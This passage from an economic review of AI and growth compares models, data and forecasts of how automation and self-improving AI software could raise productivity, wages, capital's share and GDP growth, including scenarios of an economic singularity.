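However, the gap is sensitive to the automation rate, changing by about 0.4 points for every 0.1-point change in the rate. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, reports a gap of 5 points and an automation rate of 2 per cent. Putting 2 per cent into the formula instead of 1.7 gives exactly that gap, so a revision of 0.3 points to the rate is enough to explain why the March draft has a gap of 3.6 points instead.

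| Assumption | Gap between machines and people (points a year) | TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate (σ = 0.3) | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| Automation rate half as high | 0.1 | No figure given |

*Private business. All results are lower limits.*

Halving the automation rate removes almost the whole result. The lower limit falls to 0.1, so machines may still have improved much faster than people, but the method can no longer show it. An error of this size is quite possible, because it is hard to say what percentage of "management" machines did in 1967, and a language model asked for a number will give one whether or not the literature contains an answer. The printed instructions for car making even refer to the "fraction of farms" that had automated each task, apparently left over from the agriculture version. Jones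 and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. Repetition would reveal random errors, but not a consistent tendency to overstate automation.

Young's statistical evidence, which uses no such list of tasks, is mixed. In the model that fits his data best, shifts of tasks between capital and labour account for a sixth, or at most a third, of TFP growth. In the second-best model, they could account for all of it. Jones and Tonetti define automation's contribution differently from Young, because they include all later improvements in machines on tasks that machines have taken over. Together, the two studies make it likely that automation changed which tasks people and machines do, but its share of growth remains very uncertain.

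### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

If growth were about to accelerate sharply, some economic statistics should change first. Nordhaus proposed six tests for such changes, based on a model in which computers and software can replace other inputs more and more easily. Two tests showed trends toward acceleration, but so slow that the economy would need about a century or more to reach it. The other four tests failed. According to the forum post *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, the results imply that a singularity is unlikely before 2100.

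The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since returned to the question, on the grounds that AI has advanced faster than almost anyone expected. Its Takeoff Tracker follows direct measures of economic impact. The table compares Nordhaus's results with recent US figures, most of them from Carollo and colleagues, Jones and Tonetti, and Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026).

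| Expected sign | Nordhaus's result | More recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Faster in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Rising slowly | 42% in 2023, compared with an average of 35% since 1950 |
| Capital gets much cheaper | Slow decline outside computing | Memory chips have become more expensive |
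| The capital stock grows faster than output | It was growing more slowly | Business investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982 |
| Information capital dominates the capital stock | Rising slowly | Computers earn 3.0% of business income, down from 4.3% around 2000 |
| Wages grow faster | Wage growth was slowing | AI's effects on the labour market are small and mixed |

The capital share has moved furthest in the predicted direction. In Young's data, labour's average share fell from 62 per cent in 1987–2004 to 57 per cent in 2004–2021. At that pace, the capital share would take about 160 years to reach 90 per cent.

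The tests rest on Nordhaus's model, in which information is a gross substitute for other inputs, so its share of income has to rise. In a weak-link model, computers' share falls with progress because their price falls faster than their use grows. The capital share can also stay near its present level for decades while machines take over nearly every task. The failed tests are therefore good evidence that the American economy is not already well along Nordhaus's path, but much weaker evidence against other routes to rapid growth.

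The figures for computers are also dated. Jones still used them in slides from May 2026, but they come from a December 2024 release and miss most of the recent investment in AI. A rise in computers' share of income while computing kept getting cheaper would be more interesting than the size of the investment itself, because it would suggest that the economy had become better at substituting extra computing power for other inputs.

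### Productivity and investment in 2026

American output per hour grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6 per cent a year since, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). It has recently grown faster, and economists disagree about why. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson sees the doubling of productivity growth in 2025 as the start of a "harvest phase". Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, think that the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI, and that AI's effect is still small. Furman sees faint signs of an effect, but calls them "debatable and not large".

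Brynjolfsson bases his case on the productivity J-curve, a theory he developed with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, also uses it to describe the AI transition. Suppose an insurer takes five of its 100 staff off claims for a year to rebuild its procedures around AI. Recorded productivity falls by 5 per cent, although the firm has built something valuable. If all 100 staff can later handle 10 per cent more claims than at the start, productivity appears to jump by 16 per cent, from 95 to 110 per cent of its original level.

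The mechanism is plausible, and Carollo and colleagues report that most firms still use AI only lightly or not at all, so much of the reorganisation may be still to come. But the theory is consistent with both weak growth now and strong growth later, so one good year is poor evidence for it. Even if productivity growth stayed at twice its 2010s rate, it would only match that of 1995–2004, a boom that ended without changing the long-run trend.

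Investment has changed much more than productivity. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that the combined capital investment of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025, and is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026. He estimates that planned American data centres would require investment averaging 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than railways or electrification took. Furman estimates current spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 per cent of GDP, or $840 billion a year.

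Yet Furman finds that the buildout has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. He ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the extra spending. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. When an American firm buys a chip made in Taiwan, investment rises and net exports fall by the same amount, so GDP does not change. Adding the effect of higher share prices, which make households feel richer and spend more, brings the total to 0.6 per cent. Furman stresses that these estimates come from a single model. They cover only the demand for goods and workers, and leave out anything the data centres help people produce.

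Imports do not reduce *world* output. But $840 billion is less than 1 per cent of gross world product, so data-centre construction would have to become many times larger to bring world growth near 30 per cent.

The financing is also relevant to the AK model, in which machines earn enough to pay for more machines. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 the five companies' capital spending will for the first time exceed the cash their operations generate, even though that cash includes profits from advertising, shopping and ordinary software. They are covering the difference with leases, joint ventures and debt. So far, the companies' other businesses and outside investors are paying for much of the growth in AI capital. This growth may also be displacing other investment. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 per cent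 of GDP since 2023–24.

The spending does show how much the companies expect to earn. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that investment on this scale is consistent with a possible boom that would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. That would be an enormous but one-off gain for one sector. Investors have also been badly wrong in earlier booms.

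### What GDP leaves out

GDP records what people pay for, so it can miss much of what a new technology does for them. If someone who used to pay a translator $50 for a letter now uses a free chatbot, GDP falls by $50 even though the person is better off. If they then translate 20 more letters that they would never have paid for, GDP does not change. The benefits of a technology can be larger than the income of the firms that sell it. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites studies that found large gains to households from online shopping and good internet access.

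GDP can also overstate progress. It counts a data centre as output when it is built, even if nobody needs it, and it does not subtract depreciation. If chips last five years, a company with $1 trillion of them has to spend $200 billion a year to replace those that wear out, and all of that spending enters the investment figures. Output after depreciation is the better measure for the AK model, where growth depends on what machines produce beyond their own replacement.

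Errors of this kind might hide a decade of good growth, but they could hardly hide an economy growing by 30 per cent a year, because it would need far more power stations, factories and vehicles every year, and those are easy to count. Young considers how wrong the official figures would have to be for his data to fit a more conventional account of technology. In one case, true TFP growth since 2004 would have to be four times the recorded 0.3 per cent a year, which he finds implausible. Even that would add only about one percentage point to annual growth.

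### Why research could accelerate before the statistics do

AI's effect on scientific progress is slower to show up in GDP than its other effects. Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to be speeding up research, and give as one example the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Such a result adds almost nothing to GDP. Any value it has outside mathematics would appear when someone used it to design a better aircraft or weather model, and would then be counted as part of the value of that product.

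The same applies to the software loop, which Forethought's essay suggests could produce dramatically better AI within months. Suppose λ/β is 1.2 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months. Software would then become about 1,000 times as efficient in 19 months. Statistical agencies would publish about six quarterly GDP reports in that time, and they could all look normal because a company does not sell the research it uses internally.

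There would be more warning of an acceleration across the economy than of one inside the laboratories. Better software can raise output by 30 per cent a year only if firms adopt it and machines also do the physical work. That would mean building robots, power stations and chip factories on a scale that would show up in investment and trade statistics. A production-led acceleration, driven by machines that build more machines, would also show up in these statistics from the start.

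Measures such as productivity and the capital share can confirm that a transformation has reached the economy, but they are poor predictors of one that starts in research. Earlier signs would have to come from AI companies' internal figures, and the companies decide which of these to publish. Examples include the share of research tasks that AI completes without help and how quickly the computing power needed for a given result is falling.

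## Simulations calibrated to data

Economists have no data on an economy with far more capable AI, so they have used growth models to simulate one. They set most of a model's parameters by calibration, which means choosing values that make the model reproduce known facts. For example, if workers earn 60 per cent of income, the modeller sets the labour share to 60 per cent.

Calibration keeps a model consistent with past data, but it does not test whether the equations are right. It also cannot supply every number. Modelers can estimate from data how much work AI does now, but they have to assume how much it will do in 2030.

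The projections range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year to infinite output within six years. Anton Korinek is an author of both the six-year model and another that cannot produce a singularity, so differences in temperament between economists do not explain this range.

### Adding up savings task by task

The smallest estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It relies on Hulten's theorem, which says that a small cost saving on any activity raises TFP by the saving multiplied by the activity's size relative to GDP. If bookkeeping amounts to 1 per cent of GDP and AI makes it 20 per cent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2 per cent. Adding this up over all the work that AI affects gives

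TFP gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks exposed to AI × fraction of those worth automating × saving in labour costs.

Acemoglu's inputs imply a gain of about 0.7 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year. The last column shows one set of inputs that gives the higher figure.

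| Input | Acemoglu | Inputs that give 0.7 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Fraction worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

None of the higher inputs is extreme, but together they multiply the result almost tenfold. Each input also depends on how capable the AI is. Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on experiments with early chatbots, so his result is best read as the effect of spreading that generation of AI through the economy.

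The formula also leaves out capital accumulation and faster research, two of the main forces in growth models. Higher productivity leads firms to invest more, so a TFP gain of 6.8 per cent would eventually raise output by about 12 per cent at this labour share. Because the formula excludes faster research, it could produce only a one-off gain even if its inputs were measured perfectly.

### Three scenarios for 2030

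*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds a full model of the American economy around the same formula. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude, published the paper in September. The paper's economic model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, such as managers, programmers and office staff, and all others, such as electricians and cleaners. Cognitive workers make up 62 per cent of employment, and only their work is exposed to AI. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5.

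All three scenarios start from the same figures for mid-2026. AI could affect about 14 per cent of the economy's tasks, and people used it in about 10 per cent of the cases where they could, so it was involved in about 1.4 per cent of all work. The first two percentages then follow S-shaped curves to 2030 values that differ between scenarios. Korinek and colleagues call the 2030 values assumptions and attach no probabilities to them.

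| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain in each case | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part done by AI alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
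| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average pay compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario has 2.5 times as many affected tasks as the modest one, three times as much use, and 2.7 times the gain per case (measured in logarithms). Multiplying these ratios gives the 20-fold difference between the two scenarios' effects on GDP.

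The modest scenario raises TFP by 0.7 per cent by 2030, about what Acemoglu projected for a decade. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that lets readers enter their own assumptions, some reviewers thought that even this understates what is already visible in the data, while others said that the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

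### Where the extra capital would come from

In the extreme scenario, TFP rises by 13 per cent, much less than GDP. Most of the rest of the GDP increase comes from additional capital. When AI takes over a task, the firm needs chips and data centres instead of a worker, so by 2030 the capital stock is 56 per cent larger than it would have been without AI.

This is an enormous amount of investment. American capital in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so adding 56 per cent costs almost two years of GDP. Spread over the three and a half years from mid-2026, the extra investment would average more than half of GDP every year, before replacing any chips that wore out. The substantial scenario would need about 14 per cent of GDP a year and the modest one about 2 per cent. For comparison, Furman puts current spending on data centres and their equipment at 2.5 per cent of GDP. (Rapidly falling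 chip prices would reduce the bill, but the model treats chips like any other capital.)

Korinek and colleagues assume that investors supply 3 per cent more capital for each 1 per cent rise in its rental price. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would not provide this much capital, but argue that a world market finances computing and that firms can build it within a year or two. If investors supply only 1 per cent more, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 per cent above the no-AI path instead of 32 per cent.

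The supply of capital matters even more for wages, as the results for the extreme scenario show:

| Extra capital supplied when its rental price rises by 1% | GDP | Average pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | −9% | 41% |
| 3% (main case) | +32% | +10% | 45% |
| 6% | +37% | +18% | 47% |
| Unlimited | +43% | +30% | 49% |

*GDP and pay in 2030, compared with no AI.*

If investors can supply any amount of capital at the old return, workers as a group gain from automation. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and workers can lose more from the higher price than they gain from AI's efficiency. The amount of automation is the same in all four rows, so the share of jobs AI takes over is a poor guide to how average pay changes.

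In the main extreme case, total labour income ends up almost exactly where it would have been without AI, so capital owners receive nearly all of the extra output. Pay in cognitive occupations falls, while electricians and carers earn a third more because they become scarce relative to everything else.

Whether cognitive workers mainly lose jobs or pay depends on how quickly employers can cut pay. In the main case, half of the gap between actual and market-clearing pay closes each year, and 18 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed in 2030. If pay could adjust immediately, under 3 per cent would be unemployed, but their pay would be 42 per cent below the no-AI path. If pay adjusted very slowly, it would be 3 per cent above that path, but 24 per cent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

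A transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would restore the cognitive workers' income in the extreme scenario and still leave everyone else more than 20 per cent better off. Compensation can be harder when AI adds less to GDP. If AI is as capable and widely used as in the substantial scenario, but almost always replaces workers instead of helping them, creates no new tasks, and capital is scarce, GDP rises by only 7 per cent. Compensating cognitive workers would then take 84 per cent of the gain.

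### Why growth of 15 per cent cannot last in this model

Research gets a fixed share of GDP in these scenarios, so AI raises research spending only by raising GDP. In the extreme scenario, the extra spending would eventually make the stock of ideas 10 per cent larger, but by 2030 it is only 0.6 per cent larger. These ideas make workers more productive but don't improve AI or automate anything. The scenarios leave out the loop in which better AI does the research that produces still better AI, so no parameter values can produce a singularity.

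Korinek and colleagues describe their research effects as a likely lower bound. Anthropic writes on its web page that the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI. The model's assumed productivity gains include the results of such self-improvement, but the model does not explain them.

The model also limits how far AI can raise output, because in the model AI can never do the work of the other 38 per cent of workers. If AI did all cognitive work at no cost, everyone who lost a job found another, and the capital stock fully adjusted, output would be about seven times its no-AI level, leaving aside the slow effect of extra research. Growth of 15 per cent a year could continue for only about 12 years after 2030 before output reached that level.

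Robots would remove this ceiling, but the model excludes them. That is a reasonable simplification for a forecast that stops in 2030, but it means the scenarios are evidence about the next few years, not the long run.

### Extending the history of automation

Jones and Tonetti look much further ahead and include the missing feedback from output to research. In their model, firms and governments spend a fixed share of output on research. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks in both research and production. The extra output then pays for more research.

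As in the other calculations, σ is 0.3 and people get better at their tasks by 0.5 per cent a year. The returns to research, λ/β, are one third. The remaining parameters reproduce capital's share of income and the estimated share of automated tasks in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023.

The two calibrations differ mainly in how fast machines improve. One treats AI as a continuation of earlier technologies such as tractors, computers and spreadsheets, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American private business since 1950. Growth then rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

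The other calibration assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people improve. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent in 2020, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and is close to 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve.

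The American economy has grown more slowly since 2020 than the 4 or 5 per cent a year on this faster path. Starting the same path in 2026 would move the date at which output becomes infinite to the mid-2060s. The path also requires machines for wiring houses and caring for patients to improve as quickly as computers did. Jones and Tonetti regard their two calibrations as extremes and expect an outcome between them.

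### The index of increasing returns

Whether growth eventually explodes in this model depends on an index, Φ, that measures how strongly output feeds back on itself. Suppose output rises by 1 per cent. Research spending also rises by 1 per cent, and with a λ/β of one third, the stock of ideas is eventually a third of a per cent larger. The index is the further rise in output that these ideas cause:

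Φ = (λ/β) × [θ_people + (s/(1 − s)) × θ_machines].

The two θ terms measure how much people and machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1 per cent, and s is capital's long-run share of income. The factor s/(1 − s) reflects both the importance of machines in production and the extra capital that accumulates when output rises. The formula applies to the middle case, in which the share of human tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

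| | Historical patterns | Computer-like progress |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in ideas after output rises by 1% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Improvement in people | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| Improvement in machines | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Further rise in output (Φ) | 0.95% | 2.06% |

If Φ is above one, each gain in output leads to a larger one, and growth explodes. If Φ is below one, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. With Φ at 0.95 and the population growing by 1 per cent a year, the long-run growth rate is 19 per cent a year, which is very high for a calibration meant to represent business as usual. But the economy takes centuries to approach this rate, so growth is still only 2.5 per cent in 2075.

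The long-run rate is extremely sensitive to Φ. It would be 9 per cent at 0.90 and 32 per cent at 0.97, and above one there is no steady rate at all. The index depends in turn on capital's long-run share of income, which is 36 per cent in the calibration. A share above about 38 per cent would push Φ past one, and the actual share in 2023 was 42 per cent. (The value printed for one parameter, μ, implies a share of 41 per cent. The neighbouring value in the list gives 36 per cent, so the paper has probably printed the two in the wrong order.)

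Historical data therefore cannot show whether continuing past patterns would eventually produce a singularity. This hardly matters for anyone alive today, because if Φ were 1.16, which corresponds to a capital share of 42 per cent, an economy growing by 2 per cent a year would need roughly 300 years to reach the singularity.

Weak links also delay the explosion when Φ is far above one. A simple hyperbolic equation with the same index and initial growth rate as the computer calibration would reach infinity in 23 years. The full simulation takes nearly 40 years, because tasks that still need people hold output back until machines take them over.

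### How the results have changed between drafts

Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change, and some did between the January and March 2026 drafts. In January, they found that continuing past patterns would raise income per person by 19 per cent in 2060, compared with 13 per cent in the March draft. The January draft also had an index above one and growth that reached at least 5 per cent in every scenario. In the March draft, the index for historical patterns was below one.

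Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written in July after a talk by Jones, describes a later version with σ at 0.2. In its fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, compared with nearly 10 per cent in the earlier version. A lower σ alone would slow growth, so other inputs must have changed in ways that raised it.

These revisions substantially change the results for 2040 and determine the outcome in the distant future, but growth still stays close to normal for decades if machines keep taking over tasks at roughly the historical pace. The blog's author does not dispute this, but he expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because he thinks general-purpose robots will end the historical pattern around 2030. He believes the same model would support his forecast with that date as an input.

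### Wages that rise and then collapse

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) is mainly about wages. It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that advancing technology automates the simplest first. If complexity has no upper limit and enough tasks are very complex, people always have enough work and wages can rise forever. If complexity has a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh compare scenarios in which machines reach the limit in about 20 years and in about five.

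Wages can also fall before full automation if tasks become automatable faster than the economy can build machines to do them. The following example, which shows both effects, assumes that σ is 0.5, machines do half of all tasks at the start, and workers receive 65 per cent of income.

| Tasks machines can do | Pay if the capital stock is fixed | Pay if capital grows enough to keep its return constant |
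|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.76 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 8.1 |
| 100% | 0.59 | 0.29 |

*Pay as a multiple of its starting level.*

With a fixed capital stock, automation crowds workers into fewer tasks and pay falls from the start. Pay stops falling when a worker costs no more than a machine, because firms then have no reason to automate further. With plentiful capital, pay rises faster and faster as workers concentrate on the last scarce tasks. It then drops by more than 95 per cent when machines can do those tasks too, because firms won't pay a worker more than the machine costs.

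Rising wages are therefore little reassurance about the long run, since workers in the last column are best off just before their wages collapse. A government that waited for wages to fall before planning redistribution would get no warning from wages, although the capital share would have been rising for some time.

The collapse would be sudden only if machines became able to do the last tasks at about the same time. If some tasks took decades longer to automate than others, or if people preferred human nurses and musicians, the decline would be slower or incomplete.

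### Letting computing power set the pace

The scenarios for 2030 and Korinek and Suh's simulations take the pace of automation as given. In *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model from the research group Epoch AI, the pace is endogenous, meaning that the model itself determines it. *GATE* is an integrated assessment model that links computing to the economy. Such models are best known from climate economics, where they link the physics of warming to the economy.

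Investors in the model buy computing power, and better algorithms get more out of it. As this effective computing power grows, AI can automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment. The model has no single forecast, since users of an online version can change the assumptions and see how the results change.

The amount of computing power AI needs before it can do every task is an especially uncertain input in this kind of model. But as long as effective computing power keeps growing exponentially, even a huge error in this estimate moves the date of full automation by only a few years. For example, suppose effective computing power grows tenfold a year. Full automation takes four years if it requires 10,000 times today's effective computing power, and eight years if the requirement is 10,000 times higher still.

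That result depends on computing power continuing to grow, which costs more every year. If it grew by 50 per cent a year, meeting the same two requirements would take about 23 and 45 years. The model's treatment of investment is therefore at least as important as its assumption about what AI needs to match people. Investors who expected a large return would pay for faster growth and bring automation forward, unless chip factories and power stations took too long to build.

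### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues report the fastest result. They calibrate a simple simulation of their network of research sectors to recent trends in AI progress, and assume that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The model then reaches a singularity within six years.

The six years begin when AI takes over software research, so this is not a forecast for 2032.

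The contrast with Jones and Tonetti, whose fast calibration takes nearly 40 years, is partly due to how quickly software already improves. A hyperbolic path reaches infinity after 1/(e × initial growth rate) years. If software efficiency triples every year, as in one estimate cited earlier, this takes six years even with an e of only 0.15. With the same e, an economy growing by 2 per cent a year would take more than 300 years. A weak feedback loop can therefore work very quickly if it starts in a field that is already advancing fast.

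The 5 per cent automation elsewhere allows the acceleration to spread to chips, materials and energy, if AI automates further tasks fast enough to overcome the bottlenecks.

The result depends mostly on this condition. The trends used for calibration come from a period when people ran AI research and laboratories bought far more chips every year. For the result to hold, software must keep improving at least as fast once most further progress has to come from AI itself, and better software must lead to better power stations at a speed that no economy has yet shown. The simulation shows that a singularity does not require AI to automate most of the economy first. It is much weaker evidence that six years is the right order of magnitude for anything outside software.

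### Which assumptions matter most

| Study | Work that AI automates | Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Does research speed up automation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 5% of tasks in ten years | Not needed | No | TFP growth up by less than 0.1 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | More tasks, with larger savings | Not needed | No | TFP growth up by 0.7 points a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | AI involved in 4% of tasks by 2030 | 0.5 | No | 2.4% growth in 2030 |
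| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% by 2030 | 0.5 | No | 5.4% growth in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% by 2030 | 0.5 | No | 15.4% growth in 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical patterns | Remaining tasks at about the past rate | 0.3 | Yes | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-like progress | Remaining tasks at more than twice that rate | 0.3 | Yes | Nearly 10% growth by 2040, infinite income before 2060 unless some tasks stay human |
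| Davidson and colleagues | All software research and 5% of other work | Bottlenecks considered separately | Yes | Singularity within six years |

Most of the spread in simulated growth comes from how much work AI takes over and how soon. Korinek and colleagues get growth rates from 2.4 to 15.4 per cent without changing the returns to research, the supply of capital or σ. Jones and Tonetti get results ranging from near-normal to infinite growth, mainly by changing how fast machines improve.

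Over this short horizon, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) matters much less than the choice of scenario. With full employment and unlimited capital, the extreme scenario raises output by 50 per cent if σ is 0.3, 58 per cent if it is 0.5 and 71 per cent if it is 0.75. The gap between the modest and extreme scenarios is 20-fold. Over longer periods σ becomes much more important, as in the task models.

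Whether a singularity is possible depends on research feedback, but including feedback in a model doesn't guarantee fast growth. Jones and Tonetti's historical calibration has a complete feedback loop, yet its growth in 2075 is slower than the 2030 growth in the substantial scenario, which has almost no feedback. The speed of growth depends on whether the loop runs through software, which can improve several-fold in a year, or through the whole economy, where machines have improved by a few per cent a year.

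Calibration to the past therefore helps least with the most important input, although that input can be observed as it changes. On the curves that Korinek and colleagues use, AI would be involved in about 2 per cent of all work at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4 per cent in the substantial one and 7.5 per cent in the extreme one, compared with 1.4 per cent in mid-2026. Surveys of firms and records of AI use should make it possible to distinguish the highest of these figures from the lowest well before the difference is clear in GDP.

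## Forecasts, surveys, bets and market prices

A simulation shows what follows from an assumed pace of automation, but somebody has to judge which pace is likely. Economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters have published such judgements, and a few have bet money on them. Bond and share prices may also give some indication of what investors expect.

### Published forecasts

Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, mostly over the next decade or so. They range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to the GATE model's 30. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects 0.2 points for Europe, Goldman Sachs 1.5, and the Bank for International Settlements 2.5. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reproduces a chart in which Cunningham divides the forecasters into AI insiders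 and economists. Almost all the economists expect an effect below 3 per cent a year, while the insiders expect much more, in some cases 30 per cent.

The low forecasts agree partly because they share inputs. Acemoglu, the IMF and the Penn Wharton Budget Model all assume that firms will profitably automate 23 per cent of the tasks exposed to AI. If that figure is too low, so are all three forecasts. The Bank for International Settlements assumed, rather than estimated, that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 1.5 points, based partly on the Goldman Sachs forecast, and then calculated the effect on GDP.

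Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, says he does not personally expect American growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years. Other high figures come from essays, interviews and social media. Such figures are a poor guide to what most people in the field think, because people with startling forecasts have more reason to publish them. Moll and Imas, for example, quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10 to 15 per cent, and an Anthropic researcher, Sholto Douglas, on "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

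### What surveys found

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, avoided this problem by inviting people systematically. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 per cent of the 4,866 experts they invited finished it, so the sample may still be unusual.

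Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory, all as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 per cent, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent.

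| Median forecast of annual US growth | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The typical AI expert's forecast in this sample is much closer to the economists' forecasts than to those of the insiders Moll and Imas quote. Even in the rapid scenario, no group's median forecast for the late 2040s comes near 10 per cent, let alone 30.

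The figures for 2025–29 are weak evidence about the effects of very capable AI, because the rapid scenario describes capabilities at the *end* of 2030. The forecasts for 2045–49 are more useful, because by then machines able to replace most workers at a competitive price would have existed for 15 years or more. Growth of 3.5 per cent then is consistent with the growth models, since the AK economy with A = 0.4 grew by only 3 per cent. But it requires machines to remain fairly slow at producing more machines, or something else to hold the economy back.

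Economists mostly gave the second kind of reason. They cited long delays before businesses benefit from new technologies, the years it takes to build power stations and data centres, ageing populations, trade wars, and people leaving the workforce, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey. They were also unsure. For 2045–49 in the rapid scenario, the economists' typical 80 per cent range runs from 1 to 7 per cent a year, and the AI experts' range runs from 2.3 to 9.3 per cent.

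Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, but Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy explains more of the variation in experts' long-run forecasts. Further progress in AI may therefore not settle the argument. An economist with the median views who became certain of the rapid scenario would raise their forecast for the late 2040s by only one percentage point.

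Answers also depend on how the question is asked. In a 2023 poll of European economists about world growth over the following decade, 64 per cent chose "increase (to 4–6%)", but many of them commented that they expected a smaller increase.

### Why discussion did not close the gap

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in any year before 2100. At first the median superforecaster put the chance at 5 per cent and the median AI expert at 25 per cent. They then read each other's arguments, with rewards for clear explanations and for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 per cent, while the AI experts' was still 25 per cent.

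The institute then asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to spend 20 to 80 hours each on the arguments, until they could summarise the opposing case to the other side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

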